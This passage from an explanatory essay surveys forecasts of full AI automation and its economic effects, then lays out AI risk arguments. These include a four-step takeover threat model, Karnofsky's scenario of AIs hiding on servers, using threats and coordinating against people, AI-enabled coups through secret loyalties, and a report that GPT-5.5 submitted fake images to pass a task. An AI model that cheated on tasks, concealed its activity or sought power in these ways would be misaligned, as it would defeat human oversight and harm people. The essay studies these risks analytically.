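The words "if that happened" make the 50 percent estimate conditional, so the experts' overall probability by 2050 is only about 40 percent (80 percent of 50 percent). If the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50 percent around 2057, so a headline that gave 2050 as the expected date would be about seven years too early.

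The panel probably underestimated AI progress on at least one measure, the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80 percent of the time. Its median forecast was 3.4 hours for the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2030. METR measured a model at 3.1 hours while the survey was still open. In November, METR reported a 27-hour time horizon, which implies nearly seven hours at 80 percent success on the simple curve described earlier. Software is a small part of non-physical work, but faster progress there is a reason to suspect that the 2050 date is also too late.

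The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, expects much faster progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up AI and employ the world's best human team. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance of "top-expert-dominating AI" before 2028. It describes this in one place as AI that can automate all white-collar work and in another as AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks. These descriptions differ because a system with no robots to control might automate all white-collar work but be unable to do many physical tasks.

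The main new evidence was METR's report on Anthropic, from which the group calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4 percent chance of that speedup by November. Several simple extrapolations then put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its full model that matched the new estimate, the median date was February 2027.

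Most of these methods rely on recent data from one company, so they are less independent than they look, and METR's estimates for that company are uncertain. The forecast is a reasonable response to surprising evidence, but the agreement between methods makes it look more certain than it is.

Ege Erdil's forecasts lie between these two. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), which Dwarkesh Patel published in November, Erdil gives a median of 2040 for full automation. He gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

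| Forecast | Milestone | Includes physical work | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | Better than 90 percent of professionals at most tasks | No | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | The same | No | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Unclear | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Yes | 2040 |

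Wording can't explain all of these differences. Full automation requires more than LEAP's milestone, yet Erdil expects it a decade earlier. Erdil and the AI Futures Project also make different forecasts about similar events in the next two years.

### Forecasts of economic effects

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked what advanced AI would do to the American economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents estimated how likely each of three scenarios was to best match the world in 2030.

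In the rapid scenario, AI runs businesses as well as a highly competent chief executive, outperforms all software engineers and invents important technologies by itself. Robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance. They gave a 47 percent chance to a moderate scenario, in which AI runs laboratories semi-autonomously and completes five-day coding tasks. The remaining 39 percent is for slow progress.

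*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* criticizes a similar question for making people choose between three scenarios. The 14 percent is therefore the probability that the world in 2030 will resemble the rapid scenario more than the other two. The probability that everything in that scenario will happen by then should be lower, because a world with highly capable software and clumsy robots might still fit it best.

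Economists expected only moderate effects even from rapid progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study (2026).

| Median economist's forecast | Without assuming a scenario | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth to 2050 | 2.5 percent | 3.5 percent |
| Size of the economy in 2050 | $43.7 trillion | $54.7 trillion |
| Adults working or looking for work in 2050 | 58 percent | 55 percent |

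The share of adults working or looking for work was about 62 percent at the time of the survey. Economists thought AI would cause roughly half of the forecast drop to 55 percent, or about 10 million lost jobs. They were quite uncertain about growth, but the top of their 80 percent confidence range for 2050 was 7 percent.

These forecasts are far below what growth models predict for full automation. Economists pointed to the decades it took for electricity and computers to raise productivity, to shortages of energy and chips, and to aging populations and trade wars. Those are good reasons to expect little effect by 2030, when the technology in the rapid scenario would be new, but they are less convincing for 2050, after factories have had 20 years to install robots that do nearly everything. According to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*, the researchers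 suggest that people may have anchored their answers, or stayed too close to a familiar number. Here that number could be the usual 2 percent.

Karger and colleagues also found that most of the experts' disagreement about growth came from differing views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive. Suppose two people both expect 2 percent growth without rapid AI progress. If both expect 4 percent growth with rapid progress, but one gives it a 10 percent chance and the other 20 percent, their overall forecasts are 2.2 and 2.4 percent. If both instead give rapid progress a 15 percent chance, but one expects it to bring 3 percent growth and the other 15 percent, their forecasts are about 2.2 and 4 percent.

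A later survey, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), seems to point the other way. It surveyed Anthropic's staff and American adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of American workers. But people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the strength of this link was very similar in both groups.

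The two results are compatible. Karger and colleagues studied disagreement among experts, while Sacher and colleagues compared Anthropic's employees with the public. Two people can also agree that automating jobs would raise unemployment but disagree about whether it would bring 3 percent or 15 percent growth. Anthropic's employees know the newest models well, but they have a stake in the company's success and do work that AI is unusually good at.

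### What interest rates suggest

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish look for a forecast in financial markets. Their paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2024) starts from the idea that people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. Borrowers then have to offer higher interest rates to attract money. A standard formula for the rate after inflation is

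*r* = δ + θ*g*

where *g* is the expected growth of consumption, δ is people's impatience, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If δ is 1 percent and θ is 1, growth of 2 percent a year implies an interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent implies 31 percent. Expecting AI to kill everyone would also raise rates, because nobody saves for a future they don't expect to see. Stock prices are harder to interpret, since rapid growth might raise them and expected extinction would lower them.

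Chow and colleagues find that, across countries, higher expected growth has been associated with higher long-term interest rates. They conclude that the low rates when they wrote were evidence against transformative AI arriving soon.

Their argument rules out confident expectations better than moderate ones. Suppose that people see a probability *p* that, by the time a bond pays out in *T* years, extra money will be almost worthless to them because they are either extremely rich or dead. The bond is then worth only 1 − *p* times as much as before, and its yearly interest rate rises by about

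−ln(1 − *p*)/*T*

| Probability of transformation before the bond pays out | Rise in a 10-year rate | Rise in a 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50 percent | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

A 20 percent chance of full automation within 30 years would raise the long-term interest rate by less than a percentage point, which ordinary changes in government borrowing or monetary policy could hide. A 50 percent chance within ten years would raise the rate enough to be easily noticed.

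Other objections apply even to large probabilities. Workers who fear losing their wages might save more, which would lower interest rates. Money might also remain valuable in a transformed world if it could buy a much longer life. Markets could also be wrong. An investor who bets on extinction can't collect the winnings, and one who bets on explosive growth may have to wait years for others to agree. Low interest rates are therefore useful evidence, though more of what investors believe than of what AI will do.

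### What would settle a forecast

A forecast question is *resolvable* if people who disagree about the future would agree, after the deadline, on what had happened. This requires an exact event, a deadline, a trusted source or judge, and rules for unclear cases. Moll's bet on 15 percent growth meets these conditions because official GDP figures will show who won. Questions about when HLMI will arrive don't meet them, because nobody can test every task.

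LEAP avoids this problem by having its panel vote. That guarantees an answer, but it also means that experts are forecasting one another's opinions. A panel that is slow to change its mind could delay the official arrival of AGI by years. The AI Futures Project's superhuman researcher is even harder to verify, since it depends on a choice between a company's AI and its best people. Companies are unlikely to face that choice because they can keep both.

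Here are four questions about full automation that people could settle in practice:

| Kind of test | Example | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can unaided machines match skilled workers on 1,000 tasks drawn at random from all paid work? | The sample could miss a rare task that the economy depends on |
| Adoption | Do fewer than 10 percent of adults work for pay? | People might stop working because they are rich, or keep jobs that the law reserves for them |
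| Wages | Do workers earn less than 10 percent of national income? | Demand for human services could keep the share high |
| Growth | Has world output risen 30 percent above its previous peak in one year? | Partial automation might be enough, or scarce energy might prevent it |

The capability test comes closest to measuring whether full automation is feasible. If machines passed on all 1,000 tasks, people could be 95 percent confident that machines would fail on fewer than about 0.3 percent of all tasks. But by the weak-link argument, even 0.3 percent could matter a great deal. Adoption is the best test of realized automation, while wages and growth measure its possible consequences. Someone could reasonably expect machines to pass the capability test in 2035 and the others decades later, or never.

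### Why forecasters prefer nearer milestones

Many forecasters now concentrate on the automation of coding and AI research, partly because it may determine when other work is automated. If automated research leads to an intelligence explosion, the remaining cognitive work could be automated within months or years. A forecast of full automation that assumes such an explosion will be much too early if none occurs.

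Forecasters can also check their predictions about nearer milestones and learn from their mistakes, which is not yet possible for a forecast about 2116. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events and found that measurable progress had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75 percent. But by November, the group estimated that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

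The evidence is also better, because companies can measure how much AI speeds up their own programmers. How much progress a milestone requires is still hard to estimate. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their earlier method extrapolated time horizons, although nobody knows what horizon would let a company replace its human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The horizon they assume has a large effect on the forecast. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo reduced the required horizon, at 80 percent success, from three years to one after seeing a single impressive model. Together with faster measured progress, this change moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

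Full automation depends on much that a forecast of automated AI research leaves out, including when factories will have built enough robots, when machines will be cheaper than electricians, and whether people will let machines work as judges. Someone could accept both the AI Futures Project's date for a superhuman researcher and Erdil's date for full automation, 13 years later, if they expected automating physical work to take most of the time in between.

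## How full automation is used in arguments about AI risk

Writers who warn about advanced AI often start from full automation. Machines that did all the work might take control from people, and even perfectly obedient machines could leave governments and companies with little reason to look after anyone. Economists have also asked how high a risk of extinction would be worth accepting for the wealth and longer lives such machines might bring. Much of this debate concerns *existential* risks, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes as threats from which humanity could never recover its full potential. They include extinction and a permanent loss of control over the future.

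### Machines that take control

The takeover argument has four steps:

1. Machines do every essential kind of work, including running power grids, factories and armies.
2. Some of these machines have aims that conflict with what people want.
3. People can't correct those machines or switch them off.
4. The machines get their way, and people permanently lose control.

Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that machines could win a conflict with humanity, but leaves aside why they would start one. The argument doesn't require superintelligence, only AI that can do roughly what a person can do through a computer. Developing such a system takes far more computing than running it. By the estimates in Cotra's report, the computers that trained the first one could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. That would equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age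 population, and more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces. The copies could earn money and rent more computers, so there might soon be billions of them.

The number of copies is very uncertain. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026) gives a range from thousands to hundreds of millions. A few thousand digital workers could not overpower a country. But once full automation is realized, there must be enough machines to do all the world's work, so they would be numerous by then whatever the starting number was.

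Joseph Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, splits the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070. He gives each premise a probability, assuming that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its own situation | 65 percent |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80 percent |
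| AI that never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that does but still looks attractive to use | 40 percent |
| Some of the AI in use seeks power in unintended and very harmful ways | 65 percent |
| This continues until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40 percent |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95 percent |

Carlsmith's six premises together give a risk of about 5 percent, or anywhere from 1 to 40 percent with more optimistic or pessimistic inputs. Carlsmith later raised the estimate to above 10 percent. Full automation would probably make the first two premises true, since people would have built very capable AI and put it to use. The other four multiply to about 10 percent, so on the original numbers full automation would roughly double the risk. The outcome would still depend mostly on the machines' goals and whether people could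 stop them.

A machine could be able to do all work without having aims of its own. To seek power, a system has to make plans, care about results far enough ahead for power to be useful, and expect that seizing power will work better than the alternatives. Some jobs, such as running a company, require a machine to plan years ahead and secure money and allies, but it can do this to pursue goals its owners chose. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that an economy could also run on many specialized systems, none of which plans beyond its current task.

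People who worry about takeover reply that training may produce aims nobody intended. Developers reward behavior that looks right to a grader, so a system may learn to look right instead of doing what people want. The fake images that GPT-5.5 submitted for a 3D modeling project fit this pattern. They are evidence that AI will sometimes cheat to pass a test, but that is very different from having a lasting ambition to control anything. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also found strong evidence of cheating on badly specified tasks, but no public example of AI with conflicting aims seeking power. The review predates the agents that now work for many hours without help, so its failure to find an example is weaker evidence than it was in 2023.

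The remaining link is the idea that almost any aim gives a machine a reason to seek power, because money, computers and protection from shutdown are useful for nearly everything. Some researchers have tried to prove this mathematically, but Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* argues that the proofs fall short. The best-known theorem covers only perfectly rational agents, and it counts how many possible goals would favor keeping options open. Developers don't pick an AI system's goals at random from all possible ones, so the theorem can't give the probability that a trained system will seek power. Full automation therefore doesn't imply dangerous aims, though they are a real possibility.

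### Whether people could switch them off

If machines did have such aims, people could try to retrain them or cut their power. Karnofsky answers that the machines could hide what they were doing on a company's servers, or use money and threats to get people to rent them other servers. They would behave well most of the time and wait for a chance to win, as a rebellious population does when an attack would be hopeless. There would probably be warning signs, but revolts can quickly turn into open fighting.

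Under full automation, machines would grow the food and run the hospitals, so switching them all off could kill many people. Few people might still know how to do the work themselves, because they would have had little reason to learn it. Shutting down one faulty model would be much easier if other models could take over its jobs.

Karnofsky's argument depends heavily on whether different AI systems would act together. He asks readers to assume that they would, and concludes that a balance of power between companies or governments would then offer no protection. If only one company's models rebelled, other companies' models would be about as capable and could help people defeat them. The assumption that AI systems would act together is the weakest part of the argument, although a few companies using similar training methods might well produce models with the same flaw.

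Weak links also limit what rebellious machines could do. AI that couldn't repair power lines or make chips would depend on people to keep it running, even if it could pay or threaten them to do so. Full automation would remove that protection.

### How people could lose their leverage

People might lose influence even if every machine did what its owner wanted. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, make versions of this argument:

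1. States and companies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and obedience.
2. Full automation lets them get what they need from machines.
3. Votes and property rights are too weak to make up for the lost bargaining power.
4. People lose influence over the institutions that govern their lives, and may never regain it.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with ordinary markets, in which farmers, truck drivers and baristas supply coffee because customers can pay for it. Most customers can pay because they work too. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP. If machines did the work and nothing replaced wages, companies would have little reason to make things for former workers.

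Governments depend on people's work. They tax workers' earnings, which gives them a reason to pay for schools and keep the workforce healthy. They also need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or stand by while a government falls. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its secret police. Automated security forces would end the dependence on human soldiers and police, and might also detect and break up protests before they grew.

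The loss could be relative or absolute. In the milder case, people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy, while politicians rely on AI to write and interpret laws that few people understand. In the worse case, machines outbid people for land and energy, and necessities become unaffordable even as the economy grows rapidly. Either could happen without machines plotting against people, because competition would push each company and government to hand over more decisions, and those that refused would fall behind.

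### Evidence from oil states

Some governments already depend much less on their citizens' work. Political scientists call a country a *rentier state* if the government gets most of its income from a resource such as oil. Such governments can neglect their people and still pay the army, though not all of them do.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income, a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog explain such differences by the threats that rulers face. A ruler who fears a popular revolt may buy support with clinics and schools. This supports the claim that people's leverage over rulers matters. It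 also gives reason to worry about full automation, because a ruler with automated police would have less to fear from a revolt.

Norway is the best counterexample to the claim that oil wealth weakens democracy. It had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil, with a capable civil service and little corruption. According to VoxEU's *Norway's wealth*, the main parties agreed to protect the economy from large inflows of oil money. The central bank manages the country's oil fund, which limits politicians' control over it. The fund now holds more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Research on other countries similarly finds that most states became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

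Norway is only a partial test of the argument, however, because its government still depends on its citizens. Oil supplies about 30 percent of the government's revenue, compared with 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Norwegians pay most of the rest, staff every ministry and police station, and can go on strike. Norway's institutions have coped with a government that needs its citizens somewhat less, but no country has tested whether such institutions would cope with a government that didn't need its citizens at all.

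### Votes, property and resistance

Retired people are a more encouraging case. They do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care, because they vote and because younger people expect to grow old. Votes can protect people who have little economic leverage, as long as someone carries out the result of the election. Today a large number of officials, judges and soldiers do this, and many of them would refuse to help a government that ignored a defeat. If machines did these jobs, carrying out the result would depend on the instructions the machines followed.

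Property has the same weakness. Shareholders can live well without working, but courts and police have to enforce their ownership, and states have seized property before. Property also offers little protection to the poorer half of American households, who own almost no stock. A basic income would help them, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it would shift the problem to the state. People who once paid for their government would depend on it for money, which would give the government leverage over them.

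The claim that competition would put countries at a disadvantage for supporting their people seems weaker. In a vastly richer economy, supporting everyone at today's average income would cost so little that a rival country spending nothing on its people could invest only slightly more. Competitive pressure would be greater over resources that stay scarce, such as farmland that could hold solar panels.

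In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual decline include many feedback loops that make the problem worse and none that slow it. People who saw that they were losing influence might resist by forming movements, electing different governments or refusing to use AI. The mere prospect of advanced AI might prompt them to act before the technology was ready, just as a false rumor that a bank is failing can start the withdrawals that ruin it. Jedlička calls a break in society caused in this way a "social singularity".

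This is a good reason to doubt any smooth path to disempowerment, and Jedlička doesn't claim to know which path is most likely. But strikes and mutinies work only while employers still need workers and armies still need soldiers. Meanwhile, companies that profit from automation could spend their growing wealth on influencing politics and public opinion. Unrest might also speed up workers' and soldiers' loss of leverage if a frightened government replaced unreliable soldiers with machines.

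### Coups with AI

A small group could also use automation to seize power deliberately. Coups usually require the cooperation of many people, and they can fail when soldiers stay in their barracks. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle in three ways:

- a leader replaces officials and soldiers with AI that is loyal to that leader personally
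- someone builds a secret loyalty into AI systems that the army or government later adopts
- a few people have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at hacking, strategy or weapons design

One answer is to train military AI to refuse illegal orders, and such machines might be harder to bribe or frighten than human troops. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules of this kind, along with outside checks for hidden loyalties and wider access to the most powerful systems. These measures would have to be in place before the machines were deployed, because a leader who already commanded a loyal automated army could ignore them.

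*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by the people who control AI separately from takeover by AI itself. Making AI obedient helps prevent it from seizing power, but could make it easier for its owners to seize power.

### Weighing growth against extinction

Even if the danger is real, the benefits might justify it. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, treats advanced AI as a gamble:

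1. AI could make people much richer, and might also lengthen their lives.
2. The same AI has some chance of killing everyone.
3. An extra dollar adds less to people's welfare the richer they are.
4. Using the AI is worthwhile only while the expected gain in welfare exceeds the expected loss.

In the simplest version, society chooses to use AI for *T* years. Consumption per person grows at a yearly rate *g*, and the yearly risk of extinction is δ:

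consumption = today's consumption × e^(*gT*)

chance of survival = e^(−δ*T*)

The best time to stop is when

value of a year of life = *g*/δ

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of a year's consumption. For the average American it is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption is around $40,000. Growth therefore has to be more than six times the yearly risk for the gamble to be worth starting. Jones assumes that AI raises growth to 10 percent and tries yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent, which are purely illustrative. At 2 percent, the ratio is only 5, so society should never start. At 1 percent, it is 10, and society should continue until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

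How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When someone's consumption doubles, another dollar becomes half as valuable if γ is 1, a quarter as valuable if γ is 2, and an eighth as valuable if γ is 3.

| γ | How long to use the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 | 33 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 | 4 percent |
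| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 | 2 percent |

The results differ so much because welfare has a ceiling when γ is above 1. If γ is 2, welfare in the model is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. Welfare is therefore 6 today and can never exceed 7, however much consumption grows. If γ is 1, there is no ceiling, so enough wealth can justify almost any risk.

Faster growth does little to change this. If γ is 2 and AI makes the economy grow by 30 percent a year instead of 10, the total risk worth taking rises only from about 4 percent to 5 percent. Slower growth matters more. If weak links held growth to 4 percent a year, a yearly risk of 1 percent would be too high for the average American at all three values of γ.

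Jones also considers a single gamble, in which extinction either happens at once or never does. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting.

| γ | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption immediately | 10 percent growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35 percent | 93 percent | 57 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 7.1 percent | 29 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 2.6 percent | 26.5 percent |

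The 7.1 percent figure follows from the ceiling on welfare. If people would otherwise stay at 6, moving to 7 would justify a one-in-seven risk, or about 14 percent. But ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would bring half of that gain anyway, so the acceptable risk is half as large.

Longer lives have a much greater effect on the acceptable risk. The harm of extinction and the benefit of curing disease can both be measured in years of life, and extra years don't lose value in the model the way extra dollars do. Jones assumes that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, more than even the 150 years Amodei predicts. If clinical trials and the slow pace of aging delay medical progress, as is likely, the acceptable risk falls back toward the lower figures.

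Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if lives stay the same length, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI doubles lifespans, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. Few people would accept a 91 percent chance of extinction. The model may differ from them because it treats a 10 percent chance of everyone dying as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones notes that many people consider extinction worse, in which case they should accept less risk.

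People with different incomes would also disagree about how much risk to accept, and they would have no say if a few companies decided for everyone. If γ is 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the American average, and 13 years to someone who consumes twice the average. With 10 percent growth, the poorer person would accept a yearly risk of 2 percent, while the richer one would refuse even 1 percent.

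*‘The AI Dilemma’*, an online extension of Jones's model, adds the option of pausing until AI is safer. After a 2025 correction to its code, pausing came out as the best choice under some assumptions.

Another option is to spend more on safety. In slides from February 2026, Jones starts from the usual American valuation of $10 million for preventing one death. Removing a 1 percent risk of death would be worth $100,000 to each person. Spread over 20 years, that is roughly 5 percent of GDP a year. This is an upper limit because it assumes the spending removes the whole risk. Jones considers it easy to justify a much smaller sum, about $100 billion, or a third of 1 percent of American GDP.

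### Dangers that come before full automation

A government that waited for full automation before worrying about AI would probably wait too long, because most of the dangers require less.

| Danger | Work that machines must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks or engineered diseases | One dangerous specialty |
| An intelligence explosion | AI research |
| A coup | Military, police and key government work |
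| Lost leverage | Most work that produces tax revenue, plus security |
| A takeover by machines that can manage without people | All essential work, including the upkeep of their own hardware |

Jones points out that weak links delay AI's benefits but can make its harms arrive sooner. Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them, and workers don't move between tasks. Making the output of one task unlimited raises total output by 11 percent, while cutting the same task to a tenth of its original level lowers total output by 47 percent. AI that excelled only at hacking could therefore do great damage to the financial system while adding little to growth, and AI that excelled only at virology could help someone design a virus that spreads for three months before causing symptoms.

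Qureshi likewise thinks that AI could be catastrophic without automating much work, but expects widespread automation to make most of the risks worse. Machines that already do important jobs have more resources to misuse, and automated research could produce new weapons before anyone has a defense. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objects that an economy without human workers would already contain AI capable of getting rid of people, so unemployment would be a minor concern. That is right if the machines have hostile aims, but if they stay obedient, people's loss of leverage becomes the main problem.

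Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect more time to adapt. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. New methods may appear quickly, but companies have to turn them into products, and organizations have to change how they work to use them. This could take decades in medicine and other high-stakes fields. They also argue that people would give AI important roles only after it had proved reliable in minor ones, so dangerous flaws should come to light early. They expect many people to move into supervising AI, and they want governments to make society more resilient instead of preparing for a sudden superintelligence.

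The shallow use of AI at work in 2026 partly supports the argument that slow adoption limits the risks of AI, but this argument is less reassuring about careless users. A cautious hospital can take ten years to adopt a new system, but this does little to protect anyone from a reckless company or a criminal. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X after an update. The company briefly took it offline, and people then went back to asking it questions.

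Slow adoption also does little to delay AI research. An AI company can use its own models as soon as they work, without persuading customers or regulators. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the development to prepare for is AI that can substitute for human researchers, because it could speed up everything else. New weapons and new concentrations of power would then arrive faster than human institutions could respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century in which technology advanced normally but everyone was awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

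They don't think people can leave all these problems to a future superintelligence. Some problems would arise before it existed, and some solutions would no longer be available by then. For example, rival companies and countries might agree to share power while none of them knew who would win, but the winner would have little reason to agree afterward.

Automated research deserves this much attention if it leads to an intelligence explosion, but less if it soon runs into diminishing returns. In that case, the slower spread of AI through the economy would matter more, and Narayanan and Kapoor's advice would fit better. Either way, automated research is a more useful warning sign than full automation because it would come earlier and companies can measure it as it develops.
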